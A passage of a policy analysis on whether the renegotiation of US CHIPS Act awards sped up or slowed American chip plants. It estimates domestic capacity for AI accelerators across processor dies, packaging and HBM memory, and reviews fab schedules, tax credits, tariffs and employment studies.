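- **Processor dies:** TSMC's first two fabs make 50,000 wafers a month, its December 2022 target. AI processors again get a quarter of the wafers, with the same number of dies and the same yield.
- **Packaging:** Amkor's first phase reaches the 14,500 wafers a month of its original plan. Half of them go to AI accelerators, at 16 packages a wafer, and every package works. TSMC's own Arizona packaging has not started.
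- **Memory:** Micron has no American stacking line in volume production.
- **Design:** the accelerators of 2028 need the same number of dies and stacks as a B200 and are about the same size.

| Accelerators a month that each part would allow | 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Packaging slots | 0 | 116,000 |
| HBM made and stacked in the United States | 0 | 0 |
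| **Finished with American parts only** | **0** | **0** |
| **Finished with imported HBM** | **0** | **116,000** |

With imported HBM, the country would go from finishing none of these accelerators to finishing 116,000 a month in two years, while enough dies for another 134,000 would still go abroad for packaging. This depends heavily on Amkor's plant opening on time and reaching full output within a year.

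Packaging would remain the limit across a range of possible shares. Even if Amkor gave every wafer to AI, it could package only 232,000 accelerators, fewer than the dies would allow. If it gave half, processor dies would become the limit only if AI customers got less than about 12% of TSMC's Arizona wafers.

SK hynix's Indiana plant falls between the two bottom rows because it would stack Korean dies in the United States. The plant would have to produce 928,000 stacks a month to fill all 116,000 packaging slots. If it produced 200,000 in its first months, it would supply enough American-stacked HBM for 25,000 accelerators.

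Memory limits the output of accelerators made entirely from American parts to zero in both years. More processor wafers from Phoenix or a second phase at Amkor would not change that. Raising output would require Micron to open a stacking line in the United States and supply it with DRAM from Idaho.

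## Whether renegotiation sped up or slowed the plants

Of the main American plants still unfinished when renegotiation began, TSMC's second fab is now due earlier than planned, three others are due later, and one is roughly on schedule. Micron has also added a fab that its original award did not cover. The month in parentheses is when the company or the government stated the date.

| Plant | Expected around the time of the award | Latest date | Stated reason for the change |
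|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC second fab | 2028 (April 2024) | Third quarter of 2027 (October 2026) | Customers' demand for AI chips |
| Micron first Idaho fab | 2027 (June 2025) | Mid-2027 (June 2026) | Little change |
| Micron second Idaho fab | Not in the award | Late 2028 (June 2026) | Added in June 2025 |
| Micron first New York fab | 2028 (the plan until November 2025) | Third quarter of 2030 (November 2025) | Construction times at other American fabs |
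| Amkor Peoria | End of 2027 (December 2024) | Early 2028 (October 2025) | Market demand and a larger project, according to the city |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | 2027 or 2028 (March 2024) | 2030 or 2031 (February 2025) | Business needs and market demand |

The dates mark different milestones. TSMC's are for volume production, Micron's latest Idaho dates are for first wafers, and its New York dates are for the opening of the fab. Intel announced the Ohio delay a month before the Accelerator existed.

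A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Nobody can observe the same plants under the old contracts, and demand for AI chips surged while Commerce was renegotiating. A plant that sped up might have done so without renegotiation, and renegotiation might have shortened the delay at a plant that was late.

TSMC's construction in other countries is the closest thing to a comparison. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), it was adding N3 fabs in Taiwan and Japan as well as Arizona, and building 13 wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan. In October it announced another N3 fab in Taiwan, as 张 reported. American grant contracts can't explain that expansion, so TSMC would probably have been building faster anyway.

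### The case that it sped up the work

The administration takes credit for TSMC's growth in Arizona. The U.S. Department of Commerce attributed the extra $100 billion TSMC pledged in July 2026 to that January's trade and investment deal between the United States and Taiwan.

Speaking to investors the same day, Wei thanked federal, state and city governments for their support but tied the investment to demand from American customers. When an analyst asked about the schedule, he said it would depend on the market.

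The pledge also can't add output soon. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years to go from groundbreaking to volume production. At that pace, the fifth fab, begun in December 2026, would reach volume production in mid-2030.

TSMC's second fab has a date, which makes it better evidence than a pledge. In January 2026, Focus Taiwan reported that Wei said TSMC had moved the date up because American customers urged it to go faster. Some of those customers may have wanted American wafers because they feared tariffs, so the effects of demand and policy are hard to separate. But tariffs are separate from renegotiation, and the size of TSMC's grant does not appear to have changed.

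Micron offers the best case for renegotiation itself, because its new contract changed which fabs the government was paying for. GAO describes an unnamed company that delayed two projects by two years so that it could add another elsewhere and open it sooner. The details fit Micron. Commerce OIG listed one Idaho fab in Micron's award in January 2025, and GAO's list for that July includes a second, with $1.2 billion.

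The gain is smaller than it looks, because the country gets two new Micron fabs by the end of 2028 under either plan. Under the old plan, Micron would have opened one in Idaho in 2027 and one in New York in 2028. Under the new plan, it expects wafers from two Idaho fabs by late 2028 and from the New York fab in 2030.

The change helped if New York was going to be late anyway, which it probably was. Micron told local media that it had based the new schedule on how long other fabs had taken, including TSMC's. The county blamed the delay on shortages of labor and supplies. The project also needed a federal environmental review because Micron planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands, according to the Congressional Research Service.

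It is less clear that Micron needed the $1.2 billion to build the second Idaho fab, since the money was only 4% of the $30 billion expansion that included the fab.

Amkor's larger plant is weaker evidence. GAO mentions an amendment that let a company move its project to another site in the same state, which matches Amkor's move. Commerce's flexibility may have avoided a fight with residents who feared that chemicals from the plant would get into local water. But that flexibility doesn't explain why Amkor more than tripled its investment, and the plant is now due slightly later.

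Intel received $5.7 billion at once in August 2025, when it was short of customers and cutting projects. It had canceled plants in Germany and Poland the month before. The schedules don't show that the cash sped up construction. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (June 2026) still listed Ohio for 2030 or 2031 and Fab 62 for around 2028.

The low share of working chips on each wafer, rather than a lack of cash, limited production at Fab 52. Intel said in December 2025 that the fab could start more than 10,000 wafers a week, or roughly 40,000 a month, but it was leaving part of that capacity idle until the share improved.

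The payment may still have helped keep Intel from canceling its Ohio project. In July 2025 Intel said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers, but it was still building there in June 2026. The recovery in demand for Intel's chips could also explain why construction continued.

GAO valued the government's Intel shares at about $44.6 billion in mid-July 2026, five times their value when the government and Intel agreed to the deal. That may be a "much better deal" for taxpayers, as the executive order demanded, but the gain in share value doesn't itself increase wafer production.

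### The case that it slowed the work

A slow review delays repayment to CHIPS recipients. GAO found that by July 2025 Commerce had not finished reviewing 17 of the 35 payment requests it had received. GAO does not say how long recipients waited or compare the wait with reviews under the previous administration, so the backlog alone doesn't show that renegotiation caused delays.

Later figures show no general stall. By April 2026 Commerce had paid companies other than Intel for 24 completed milestones. According to GAO, the companies had met every contractual deadline and about half of the earlier expected dates. Another 125 milestones were unfinished, and nine of those were past their expected dates.

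Late payments also matter less to the largest companies. TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026, more than nine times its entire CHIPS grant.

Federal payments matter more to smaller projects. In January 2025, Commerce awarded $100 million each to three research projects on advanced packaging. It paid one recipient about $11.3 million for work through April 2025, then nothing for the milestones completed over the next ten months. The recipient stopped work in February 2026. Commerce terminated another award in April before paying anything, and had paid nothing on the third by July.

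This is the clearest documented case of a federal review stopping chip work. But the research office handled these awards, not the Accelerator. The awards funded future packaging methods, so the interruption doesn't explain why the United States lacks CoWoS plants today.

Uncertainty could have slowed the plants even where payments continued. Soon after the March 2025 order, Mark Skinner of SSTI, an organization that follows regional technology policy, wrote that some projects had been on hold since the change of administration. He reported fears that reopening signed contracts would delay the projects further.

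Those fears had a precedent. In January 2024 TSMC delayed its second Arizona fab by at least a year, citing uncertainty about CHIPS funding among its reasons. Samsung and GlobalFoundries also changed or held back plans while they waited for federal money. These cases show that doubts about funding can affect a schedule, and that the Biden administration's slow award process disrupted companies' plans too.

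There is little evidence that this happened again in 2025. The Congressional Research Service reviewed the reasons companies gave for changing their schedules, and no company in its examples blamed renegotiation. This is only weak evidence that renegotiation caused no delays, because a company negotiating with Commerce has good reason not to criticize it in public.

As of June 2026, 12 companies had preliminary terms but no final award. At least two of them, Bosch and Powerex, received final awards by mid-July. None of the 12 was planning a fab for leading-edge processors or memory, so the wait for awards has little bearing on AI accelerators.

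Critics have a stronger argument about Intel. Commerce now counts all six of Intel's CHIPS projects as complete because Intel has spent enough money on them, and Intel no longer has to report progress on the milestones that Commerce removed. The six include the Ohio fab, whose share of the original award was $1.5 billion. Commerce counts it as complete at least four years before it is due to make chips.

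Commerce gave up less by dropping the milestones than it might seem, since Intel delayed its Ohio fab in February 2025 while they were still in force. Withholding cash from a struggling company might have delayed the project further. But demand for Intel's chips has since recovered, and Commerce no longer has milestone payments to offer Intel for opening the fab sooner.

### The tax credit, tariffs and the Taiwan deal

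Policies outside the Accelerator's control gave chipmakers larger incentives than the grants did. The most important is probably the investment tax credit, which Congress raised in July 2025 from 25% to 35% of qualifying spending on chip plants and equipment.

Construction Dive put the cost of Micron's first Idaho fab at $25 billion, and the fab's CHIPS grant is $1.5 billion. If all the spending qualified at the new rate, the credit would be worth $8.75 billion, nearly six times the grant. The rate increase alone would be worth $2.5 billion. The real amounts will be lower because some costs don't qualify.

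The credit is also limited to projects whose construction begins by 31 December 2026. Tom's Hardware explains that a company can meet this deadline by doing physical work or by spending 5% of the project's cost.

That gives companies a strong reason to break ground in 2026 but much less reason to finish quickly. GeekRadar reported that TSMC began building its fifth Arizona fab less than four weeks before the deadline, with no public production date. The deadline can't explain the earlier date for TSMC's second fab, because that fab was already under construction.

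Tariffs give companies another reason to announce American plants. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted chips going to American data centers. Lutnick has also said the government wants a broad semiconductor tariff that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

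The US-Taiwan deal applied the same idea to Taiwanese chipmakers. Under terms announced in January 2026, a company building an American fab could import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the semiconductor tariffs. After completion, the allowance would fall to 1.5 times capacity. A company that plans a bigger fab therefore gets a bigger exemption years before the fab makes anything. This could explain part of TSMC's July pledge, but that part would be an effect of trade policy, not of a renegotiated CHIPS award.

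Labor and permits affect the pace of construction. In July 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab because it couldn't find enough workers with the skills to install chipmaking equipment. It reached an agreement with local construction unions that December. Congress had exempted some CHIPS projects from federal environmental review before Trump returned to office.

The Accelerator could help most with permits, but neither GAO nor the Congressional Research Service credits it with speeding up a permit for any chip plant.

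### What independent researchers have found

No known study isolates the effect of renegotiation on when a plant opens. The main studies of the CHIPS Act measure jobs, which are easier to count soon after a policy changes.

The best-known study is by Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025), *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued as a working paper in January 2026. They compared job growth in 149 counties that already had semiconductor plants with job growth in counties that had other high-tech employers. They then compared 83 counties that had fabs with counties that had only other kinds of chip plant. In each comparison, the difference in growth is the effect of the Act if both groups would have grown at the same rate without it.

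They estimated that the Act created 15,000 to 16,000 semiconductor jobs nationwide, plus 15,000 to 30,000 in construction and related industries. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, an economist who commented on the paper, asked whether the chip shortage of those years could explain some of the growth.

Hiring began to rise in mid-2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the Act, and most of the increase came before the Act became law in August 2022. The estimates can't measure the effect of contract changes made in 2025, but they suggest that chipmakers act on the policy they expect. If so, companies could have changed their plans in early 2025, as soon as they heard that Commerce might reopen their awards, and comparing schedules before and after each amendment would miss those changes.

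Verhoogen argues in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that the results show companies were not simply collecting money for things they would have done anyway. That supports having a subsidy, but we can't infer from it whether a subsidy works better when the government gets shares in return or sets fewer milestones.

In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, an August 2026 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Wu and Liu examined Maricopa County, Arizona, where TSMC and Intel have their fabs. For each industry, they compared the county with a weighted mix of up to 40 similar counties, chosen so that the mix's employment tracked Maricopa's before TSMC broke ground in April 2021.

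Researchers found no measurable net change in semiconductor manufacturing jobs, because TSMC's hiring offset Intel's cuts. The gains were in construction and among suppliers, averaging about 16,800 jobs from 2021 to 2025 and reaching 26,500 in 2025.

Employment around the Arizona fabs was well above its earlier average in 2025, which suggests that renegotiation did not halt work there. The figure doesn't rule out a delay of a few months at one plant, and it doesn't cover Micron, which has no fab in the county.

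Better data may eventually help. In slides published by Brookings (2025), Erten and her co-authors suggested testing whether awards work by comparing companies that had final awards with companies that had only preliminary terms. To test renegotiation, researchers would have to compare companies that amended their awards with those that didn't. This will be difficult because the 14 companies that amended their awards chose to do so and changed different things.

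Analysts also disagree about the newer research funding. In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026), Christopher Cytera welcomes the $874 million in letters of intent from July 2026. He argues that the United States will never make every kind of chip it needs, so public money should go to bottlenecks such as packaging and memory. He also likes that private investors would carry most of the commercial burden.

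GAO is much more critical of Commerce's process. It found that Commerce canceled most of its earlier research awards without a detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and lost at least two years of planning for the national research center. By mid-2026 Commerce had spent only about 5% of its $11 billion research fund.

Packaging may be a better target for subsidies than another fab, as Cytera argues, but Commerce was promising new packaging money while leaving earlier packaging awards unpaid.

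Cytera also praises the new funding for avoiding permanent state ownership, although Commerce wants a minority stake in each of the seven companies. Erten and colleagues are more wary of such stakes. They see a case for taxpayers to share the profits, but they worry about officials choosing which companies must hand over shares, as happened with Intel. They suggest loans combined with warrants, which could give the public a share of the gains with fewer of the problems of government ownership.
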